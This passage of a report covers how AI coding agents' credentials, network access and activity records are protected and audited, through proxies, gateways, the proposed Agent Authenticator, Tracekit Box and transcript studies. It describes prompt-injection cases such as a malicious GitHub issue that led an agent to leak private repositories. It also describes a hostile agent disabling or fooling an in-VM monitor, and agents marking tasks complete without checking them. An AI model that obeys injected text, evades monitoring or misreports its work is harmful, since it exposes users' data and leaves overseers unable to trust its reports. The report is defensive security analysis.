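TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* reports that OpenAI's fixes included stricter handling of input and a token with fewer permissions and a shorter lifetime. The reduced permissions probably matter more than the shorter lifetime, because an automated attack needs very little time. But as long as the token is present in the container, another flaw in the container can leak it.

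### One push through a proxy

Claude Code on the web keeps the GitHub token out of the session altogether. Suppose an agent there has fixed a failing test and wants to send its work to GitHub with a git push. Anthropic describes what happens next:

1. Git, running inside the virtual machine, connects to Anthropic's proxy and presents a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the virtual machine, verifies the credential. It also checks the repository and the branch.
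3. If the push passes, the proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.
4. GitHub receives a push with a valid token and accepts it.

A session can push only to its current working branch, and its GitHub API requests can reach only the repositories attached to that session. Anthropic even blocks setup scripts from downloading release files from other repositories. These checks are as important to security as hiding the token. If the proxy simply added the token to every request, a hijacked session could do everything the token allowed without reading it.

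The real token may grant very broad access. If a user connects GitHub from the terminal, Claude Code sends Anthropic the token that GitHub's command-line program already uses. Anthropic stores it encrypted, and the user's cloud sessions can access any repository it covers. The proxy's rules suggest that the token's access determines which repositories a user may attach, and that each session is confined to the attached ones. Anthropic's servers hold tokens for many users, so a break-in there would be much worse than a break-in at one container.

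### What a hijacked session can still do

An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can still read everything in the attached repositories, since cloning and fetching work normally. It can also push harmful code to its working branch and open a pull request, and a reviewer then has to catch that code. If the push starts a build pipeline, the new code may also run in an environment that holds the pipeline's secrets.

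Comments can be dangerous too. Claude Code has an auto-fix feature that watches a pull request, corrects failures and replies to reviewers. The replies appear under the user's GitHub name, with a label identifying them as Claude Code's. Some projects have automation that deploys infrastructure when someone posts a certain comment, and it may run regardless of the label. Anthropic suggests turning auto-fix off in those repositories.

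Turning off the session's network access does not block GitHub, because the proxy works independently of that setting. The session can still put text it has read into a branch or comment, which anyone can see if the repository is public. Attaching a public and a private repository to the same session therefore lets the agent copy from the private one to the public one. The connection to Anthropic's API also stays open when the network is off, and Anthropic notes that data may leave through it.

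The proxy also can't protect a key that someone has committed to the repository, because the key arrives with the code. An uncommitted key can also reach the session if the user starts it from a repository that has no remote copy. Claude Code then uploads the local copy, including uncommitted changes to files that git tracks. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest keys or passwords, and sends the committed version if there is one. On Windows outside WSL, it uploads those changes too.

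Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to other services' API keys, which its cloud environments previously had nowhere safe to store. A newer feature, network secrets, stores the key on the environment. After a request leaves the virtual machine, a proxy adds the key if the request is for a host the user has listed (Anthropic).

Hiding the key from the session prevents copying but doesn't change the key's permissions. If PocketOS had stored its unrestricted Railway token this way, an agent in that environment could still have deleted the database without learning the token. The feature would have helped against a stray token in an unrelated file, because that file would not have been on the machine. An overly permissive key is still dangerous behind a proxy unless the proxy also inspects the request, as the git proxy does.

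### Running the tools on the customer's systems

Some companies do not want an outside provider to run commands on their code, or need agents to reach services that are closed to the internet. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced two options for Claude Managed Agents, its service for agents that companies build themselves (InfoQ, *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems*, 2026).

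The first, self-hosted sandboxes, splits the harness in two. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers, while the commands run on the customer's machines or with a sandbox provider such as Cloudflare or Vercel. In Vercel's version of the credential proxy, a firewall adds the key to requests bound for approved addresses.

The second option, MCP tunnels, connects an agent to MCP servers inside a private network. The customer installs a small gateway that makes a single outbound connection, without opening the firewall to incoming traffic or giving the servers a public address. According to VentureBeat, agents in most production deployments carry their own tokens, so compromising an agent also exposes its tokens. With a tunnel, the credentials for the private service stay out of the agent's context. The agent can still call any tool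 the MCP server offers, including any that delete things.

In August, Anthropic began a public beta that lets companies run whole Claude Code sessions on their own machines. It recommends its hosted service for most companies, because those that run their own sessions have to maintain the machines. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* says that code, build outputs and secrets stay with the customer. But Anthropic still receives the conversation, including any code that Claude reads, and stores the transcript. The May announcement's claim that files and repositories "don't leave" the customer's perimeter is true of the stored copies, but the model needs a file's contents to work on it.

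Moving a session in-house can make the protection of credentials worse:

| | On Anthropic's servers | On the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub credential | Outside the virtual machine, added by the proxy | Supplied by the customer, unless it turns on Anthropic's git proxy |
| Other API keys | Network secrets, added outside the virtual machine | No network secrets; the customer has to arrange its own protection |
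| Network limits | A list of approved sites by default | Whatever the customer enforces at its own network boundary |

Anthropic warns that Claude can use any GitHub credential a session can read, with all the access that credential grants. It advises customers to issue a short-lived token for each session and destroy the container afterwards. The optional git proxy removes the need for a GitHub credential in the session, but it works only with repositories on github.com and supplies no credentials for private packages that the project fetches from other repositories. A team with many such dependencies has to attach each of those repositories, which widens what the session can reach.

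Any member of the customer's Anthropic organisation can start a session on a shared machine. If an administrator connects Slack channels, by default anyone in the Slack workspace can too, even without a Claude account. Anthropic therefore advises keeping on the machine only data and credentials that all of these people are allowed to read. In a permanently running group of machines, each machine also holds a secret that can be used to claim any session waiting in the queue, and code in any session can read that secret. Customers can avoid this by starting a machine for each job and giving it a single-use work order instead of the secret.

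### A gateway that knows which agent is calling

Claude Tag, which brings Claude into Slack, has another way to reach private services without storing their passwords. Anthropic's *Connect a gateway* describes a gateway that the customer runs in front of its internal systems. Each request from Claude carries a signed token that expires after ten minutes and identifies the customer and the agent, which is Claude in a particular Slack channel. The gateway checks the token, determines what the agent may do and forwards the request with the customer's own credential. A proxy attaches the token at the edge of the network, so neither the model nor the sandbox receives it.

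Here the customer's software makes the decision, so a company can let the agent in its finance channel read invoices and refuse the same request from the agent in its marketing channel. But Anthropic issues every customer's tokens, so a gateway that verified only the signature would also admit other companies' agents.

Anthropic tests for this mistake when a customer connects a gateway. It sends a token that is valid except that it names a different organisation, and it won't register the gateway if the request gets through. An administrator can skip the test by giving a reason, which the console displays. That seems a sensible compromise for a gateway that isn't online yet, but an administrator could also skip the test just to save time.

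### Network access as an inherited power

An agent session on a company's internal network can do damage without a stolen password. Companies often protect internal tools mainly by keeping outsiders off the network, and some of those tools require no login.

OpenAI added private networking to Codex's cloud service in October 2026, using Tailscale's software. Tailscale did not know about it in advance. In a post on 6 October, Tailscale warned that Codex could reach nearly everything on a customer's network. Codex could have this access because, by default, a machine that joins with a user's key inherits that user's access, and Tailscale's standard rules let every device on the network connect to every other.

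Customers give the agent its own identity by attaching a tag to the key they issue to Codex. Tailscale advises them to tag their resources too and grant the agent access only to those it needs. A tag alone would change little on a network that still has the standard rules, because those rules also cover tagged devices.

OpenAI's instructions call for a reusable key because every new cloud task starts a new machine. Anyone who obtained that key could presumably add their own machine, so there is good reason to follow Tailscale's advice to set an expiry date. Tailscale also recommends logging network traffic, but only its Premium and Enterprise plans include those logs.

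Codex's connection carries web traffic, which is all that most internal dashboards and APIs need. It doesn't accept incoming connections, and it can't use SSH, the usual way of logging in to another machine.

When agents share an identity, the network can identify a connection only as coming from "Codex", not from the person who started the task. In November, Tailscale described a different approach for Grok Bot, an agent from xAI. The bot's machine carries its user's identity, so logs show whose agent it was, and a separate marker identifies it as a bot. In Tailscale's example, engineers can reach production databases from their ordinary devices, but their bots can reach only chosen MCP servers.

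The example begins by restricting all existing rules to human-operated devices. Without that line, the bot would inherit the engineer's access to the databases. The marker requires a Premium or Enterprise plan, so customers on other plans have to use tags.

Both approaches control where an agent can connect, but not what it does there. A rule that lets an agent reach a database can't allow queries while blocking deletions. That requires a database credential without permission to delete.

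### The Agent Authenticator and its four failure classes

Proxies, gateways and network tags each solve part of the problem, and each provider builds its own. In November 2026, Ganesan proposed a common design called the Agent Authenticator. It starts from five incidents and sorts their causes into four classes of failure:

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | Programs near the agent can read a credential, and anyone who copies it can use it from anywhere | The Nx malware took tokens from developers' disks |
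| Controls inside the agent | Material that misleads the agent can also disable its safeguards | Repository settings that bypassed the trust question |
| Excessive scope | A credential permits far more than the task needs, for far longer | The GitHub MCP incident |
| Missing attribution | A service can't tell an agent from its user, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it | None of the five incidents has this as its listed cause |

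In the GitHub MCP incident, which the security company Invariant Labs reported in 2025, a malicious public issue led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. The agent used a token that covered everything its user could reach. The token allowed each request, so GitHub accepted them. Keeping the token in a hardware chip or behind a proxy would not have helped on its own, because nobody had to steal it. If the session had been limited to the public repository, the agent would have had no private data to publish.

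Existing tools address some of these failures. Ganesan takes as a pattern the passkey, a login key that a phone or computer keeps in secure hardware and uses for only one site. A passkey can't be copied or typed into a fake site, but a person must confirm each use, so an unattended agent can't use one. Proxies and password vaults keep a secret away from the model, but Ganesan objects that the secret behind them is still a bearer token and that every provider implements them differently.

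The Agent Authenticator would be a separate program that holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, one for each service. Take an agent that prepares a new release of a package:

1. When the developer first connects the agent to the package registry, the authenticator creates a key for that registry. The developer reads a plain-language mandate and signs it with their own passkey. The mandate limits the services and actions the agent may use, sets an expiry date and lists the actions that need fresh approval.
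2. The agent later asks to publish the release. The harness reads the registry's address from the live connection, so a misled model can't obtain a signature meant for some other site.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If publishing needs approval, it sends a summary of that release to the developer's phone.
4. The developer approves. The approval covers only this action, and an attacker can't reuse it for another.
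5. The registry verifies the signatures, the mandate and the approval, then issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

For routine actions, such as pushing to a branch, the mandate is enough and no one gets a prompt on their phone. An agent that hands work to another agent can pass on only part of its authority. If a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key under a narrower mandate, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. The authenticator would also keep signed records of the actions it allowed or refused.

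Services could base their rules on how well the hardware protects a key. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys held in ordinary software up to keys in a protected cloud environment that also isolates the agent's code. A registry could then require publishers to meet at least the second-highest level, which a laptop with a security chip would typically reach.

### How much the design would have prevented

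Ganesan judges, from analysis alone, that the authenticator would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. Ganesan had not built a full implementation, so has not measured its speed or how people would use it.

Ganesan's claim that the design would have blocked the Nx theft seems too generous, because the malware took developers' own tokens and login keys. Ganesan reasons that it would have found no credentials on disk, but that would be true only if people also stopped keeping their own credentials in files. The human approval in step 4 is a more persuasive defense against a malicious package release. Nx has already added a similar check, which requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

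In the GitHub MCP case, Ganesan expects a mandate to contain the damage by listing the repositories the agent may use. This works if the developer lists only the public one. In Levi's test of GitHub's workflow system, the agent's access to private repositories was deliberate, and a mandate granting the same access would have allowed the same leak.

A mandate suits the PocketOS case better, because it can permit changes to web addresses but forbid deleting storage. It could also require approval for each deletion, which is close to the confirmation Crane asked for. However, Railway would have had to support mandates. A tired user can also approve a bad request as easily on a phone as on a laptop. Ganesan acknowledges this risk and says user studies are needed to find out whether people read such requests carefully.

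The design is also weaker on a laptop than in the cloud. Secure hardware prevents malware from copying a key, but malware running as the user could still request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it started, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request. An attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. Actions that need approval would still be protected, but routine ones such as a push might not be.

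Services would have to accept the new signatures for the scheme to be useful. Ganesan tries to make that easier by building on standards that many services already support, including OAuth and existing git login methods. For a service that supports none of these standards, the authenticator would fetch an ordinary token through a broker and keep it away from the model, much as Anthropic's proxy does now.

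## Records of what an agent did, and who can read them

The Agent Authenticator would keep signed records of what it allowed, but a company that uses agents today has to investigate with the records it already has. In August 2026, Anthropic began letting employers on its Enterprise plan read transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their employees' computers. Employers get the transcripts through the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software retrieve records of how its staff use Claude.

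### What the employer receives

Anthropic's servers assemble each transcript from the requests that Claude Code sends to the model, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. The employer doesn't have to install anything on the employee's laptop, and deleting the local transcript doesn't affect the server copy.

Each session record contains the conversation, tool output, timestamps, and the user's verified ID and email address, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. New messages normally become available within minutes. The API cuts long tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more.

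Anthropic stores each message for six years by default, and the employer can choose another period. The limit is 30 days for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's arrangements for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

### What the transcript misses

Anthropic records only what reaches its servers, so the transcript shows "what Claude was asked to do and what it returned". A hook that starts a program on the laptop may leave no trace in the transcript, and malware that copies the agent's login from the disk leaves none. *Securing Claude Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) also lists local settings and other companies' models among the gaps.

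No single maker's records can close that last gap. The same article cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals commissioned by Token Security, a company that looks for AI agents on its customers' systems. In the past year, 82 per cent had discovered an agent that their security, IT or governance teams did not know about, although 68 per cent rated their visibility into agents as high.

The API also leaves out Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, authenticate with an API key, or reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform. Agents in build pipelines often use API keys, as Cline's triage agent did. The employer may therefore be unable to retrieve transcripts of the sessions that strangers can most easily influence.

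Even when a session is captured, the transcript omits the model's reasoning, the system prompt and the configuration of MCP servers, and it replaces images and PDFs with placeholders. If harmful instructions arrived in a PDF, the reviewer may see what the agent did next but not what misled it. The transcript does include text from memory files, but with the same label as the user's own messages, so a planted instruction can look like something the user typed.

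### One upload in three records

Suppose an agent reads a project file that contains hidden instructions, then uploads a customer list to a file-sharing service that the company has approved. Three records could show part of this:

| Record | What it would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The user's request, the text of the misleading file, the upload command and the reply | Anything the command did without reporting it |
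| The operating system's or sandbox's log | The program that ran, the time and the service's host name; the file it opened, if someone had turned on read logging | The reason for the upload and, unless a proxy decrypts the traffic, the account that received the file |
| The service's log | The account, the time, the network address and the type of action | The instructions behind the request, and usually whether a person or an agent sent it |

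A service may record little about an event. An example event in Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives the user's ID and email address, the network address, the browser, the time and the type of action.

The service's log entry for the stolen list could look like any other upload, because the company had approved the destination, the credential was valid, and its scope included uploads. The log shows that the request passed those checks, but it can't show whether the employee wanted the upload. If the agent used the attacker's key, as in the Cowork case, the event would normally appear in the attacker's account, where the company can't read it.

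Anthropic writes that once a tool's output has misled an agent, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call", with no sign of the theft. It therefore tries to inspect tool output before the model reads it. Its description applies to the service's log, but the transcript may still contain the hidden instructions shortly before the upload. An investigator would do best to compare the two records by time and user. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that its transcripts and the event logs Claude Code can export share user and organisation identifiers, which makes the records easier to match.

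The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends that organisations keep agent transcripts together with the sandbox's access, proxy and network logs, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Staff should be able to analyse these records in near real time and later. The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity, which would make the agent's actions distinguishable from its user's in the service's log. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this interim advice to 20 August 2026 and says formal guidance will replace it.

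### Isolation hides the agent from security software

Cowork runs local sessions in a virtual machine, which keeps them away from the user's other files. The company's security software monitors the laptop for suspicious programs and file changes, but it can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which it detects as a single program.

Corporate security teams raised this with Anthropic while evaluating Cowork. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes "is not the same as live monitoring". Such logs can help explain a theft, but they and the transcripts from the Compliance API arrive too late to stop it.

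Anthropic offers two faster options. Claude Code can stream events to a server that the employer runs, using a common standard called OpenTelemetry. These events include device details that the API lacks. By default, they record the size of a tool's result and whether the tool succeeded, but not the result's content. The second option, inference hooks, sends prompts to the employer's security server before the model processes them. The server can then refuse a prompt, but only if it recognises the prompt as dangerous.

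A monitor inside the virtual machine would restore some of the lost detail, but Ghosh argues that a hostile agent could shut it down or feed it false information. Ghosh proposes recording the agent's actions from outside the virtual machine instead.

### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an open-source system from October 2026, puts each job in its own small virtual machine with no network card. Everything that leaves has to pass through one of a few channels that the host computer controls, which Ghosh calls doors. A separate program, the signer, decides what may pass and signs a record of each decision. The agent can't reach the signer. A job runs like this:

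1. Tracekit Box copies the project into the virtual machine, leaving out the git history and files that usually hold credentials.
2. The operator starts the agent. The signer checks the command against its rules before it runs.
3. The agent tries to contact a website. A proxy on the host refuses internal addresses, and the signer has to allow every other connection. If the site isn't on the operator's list, the connection also waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.
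4. If the site needs a key, the agent sends a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real key only for the sites the operator has named, and only in one part of the request.
5. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a list of edits. The signer decides on every file before Tracekit Box writes any of them to the project. Changes to files that control the build pipeline need the operator's explicit consent.
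6. Tracekit Box exports the records as a single file that anyone can check offline.

Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an entry breaks the chain. To avoid unnoticed gaps in the record, Tracekit Box won't start without a signer, and if the signer stops responding, nothing more can leave. If it can't save an important record, it stops the virtual machine and notes the loss.

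On 26 October 2026, Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks in 28.5 seconds, including downloading a system image and starting the virtual machine. These included checks that the virtual machine had no network card, that the proxy blocked a key in the wrong part of a request, and that the exported record passed verification. Each check covered one representative case.

Ghosh also fed malformed data to the parts of the system that read input from the agent or websites. This exposed nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the signed record listed only the approved one. A valid signature would not have revealed the error, because it shows only that nobody changed the record after signing.

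The published demonstration produced 102 signed records, including decisions on seven commands and 39 connections. A person typed the commands, so the demonstration doesn't show what a record of an agent's work would look like. The signer's default rules flagged all 39 connections, including ordinary package downloads, so the flags would not have helped a reviewer choose which ones to inspect.

Ghosh has not measured how much Tracekit Box slows an agent down. Tracekit Box needs a Linux host that supports hardware virtualisation, can use only public system images, and limits the agent to web connections. Anything the agent changes outside the project folder disappears when the job ends.

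Tracekit Box records activity at the access points it controls and very little else. If the agent runs a script that starts a hundred commands, the record doesn't list them individually. Tracekit Box also limits which sites the agent may contact, but it doesn't check what the agent sends them. On most encrypted connections, the proxy can read only the site's name and port. The upload of a stolen customer list could therefore appear in the signed record as another permitted connection.

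In all the published runs, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of Tracekit Box, so another program running under that account could have forged a record, though the agent could not. A separate account for the signer would fix this, and a witness on another machine could detect later changes to the records. The first version also lacks an extra layer of confinement around the virtual machine, and nobody has yet tested it with a capable agent trying to escape.

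### How much there is to review

A complete record may be too long for anyone to read. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) uses 45 sessions from one developer's work with VS Code's Copilot agent between April and October 2026. These sessions contained 102,233 records, including 20,577 tool executions. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each execution would need about 57 hours.

Reading only part of each transcript saves time but can miss much of the data. Six long transcripts held almost half of the data, and a tool that loaded only two megabytes of each transcript would have missed 48 per cent.

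Software can pick out the sessions that most need attention. Khan and Kumar K S looked for code changes that the agent had not checked. They estimate that 23 per cent of code-editing episodes (range 17 to 36 per cent) ended with unchecked changes, where an episode is the work between one prompt and the next. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check in between.

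These rates come from one developer and one product, and the first author judged the samples used to measure the software's accuracy. The prototype also counts a failed test as a check. It can show a reviewer where a check is missing, but it can't confirm that the rest of the code works.

The study also shows how to keep a useful record without keeping the content. The prototype discards prompts, messages, commands, file contents and tool output before saving anything, and scrambles file paths. It keeps the type and time of each event, the session it belongs to and whether the action succeeded. The resulting ledger is 15.2 megabytes, a fifth of the original size, and a laptop can verify it in about a third of a second. Khan and Kumar K S published only totals and kept the transcripts private.

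The ledger chains its entries together much as Tracekit Box does, and it detected a change made to one entry in a test. But it doesn't sign the entries, so someone able to rewrite the whole ledger could presumably rebuild the chain. It would also be little help in investigating the stolen customer list, because it could show that a command had run but not what the command sent.

Someone also has to act on what a record shows. OpenAI recorded warnings weeks before it recognised that its agents had intruded into Hugging Face in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

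For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent and monitoring it in real time. It also suggests starting autonomous work during office hours, when more people can watch. Staff should be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the program. Earlier guidance from the NCSC and its international partners, which DIGIT quotes, warns that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

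### Secrets and personal data in the record

A record made for security can itself be worth stealing. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like credentials in 1,326 records, spread across 16 of the 45 sessions. Many may be false matches, but 208 closely matched the format of a real token, and these included five different tokens. Only 44 of the records were human prompts. The rest were the agent's own messages and tool inputs, so a secret can spread through a transcript after a user mentions it once.

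The Compliance API does not mask credentials or personal data, so an employer that turns it on may end up with an archive of passwords and customer details that lasts much longer than the copies on employees' laptops.

The employer can't delete a Claude Code transcript through the API. If the employer shortens the retention period, the API immediately stops returning older messages, but Anthropic still stores each message for the period that applied when Anthropic captured it.

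Anthropic limits who can open this archive. Its *Access the Compliance API* explains that only the primary owner of a customer's account can turn the API on. The primary owner can create a key that covers every linked organisation, and other owners can create keys for their own organisations. Ordinary administrators can't open the settings page.

A key with permission to read user data, though, can retrieve the captured sessions, chats and files of everyone in the organisations it covers. Security companies have built products that connect to the API, so an employer may also give a key to an outside firm. A thief who copied such a key could read far more than one developer's laptop contains. It would be safer to keep the key off any machine where a coding agent runs.

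A separate feature records when Anthropic's staff read the sessions of customers who enrol, including Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* says that the feature logs only access by people, not by the automated safety systems that process the same content.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began collecting evidence on agents in October 2026. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) explains that under UK law the business using an agent is mostly responsible for the personal data the agent handles. For an employer, that presumably includes personal data in the transcripts it retrieves.

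The UK ICO's call for evidence on AI agents closed on 20 November. Its 30 questions covered tamper-evident logs, ways to identify agents and the separation of one session from another (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). It also asked who counts as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

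The code may have to reconcile the integrity of logs with customers' privacy. The NCSC wants organisations to protect agent logs and make them immutable where possible, so that investigators can trust them. But nobody can remove a customer's details from an immutable log. Filtering out content before storage, as the Soei prototype does, avoids this problem but loses detail that an investigator may need.

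A company could compromise by keeping a content-free log for years and full transcripts for a few weeks. Anthropic's settings make this awkward because the retention period for Claude Code transcripts also applies to ordinary chats, so deleting agents' transcripts sooner would mean deleting employees' chats sooner too.
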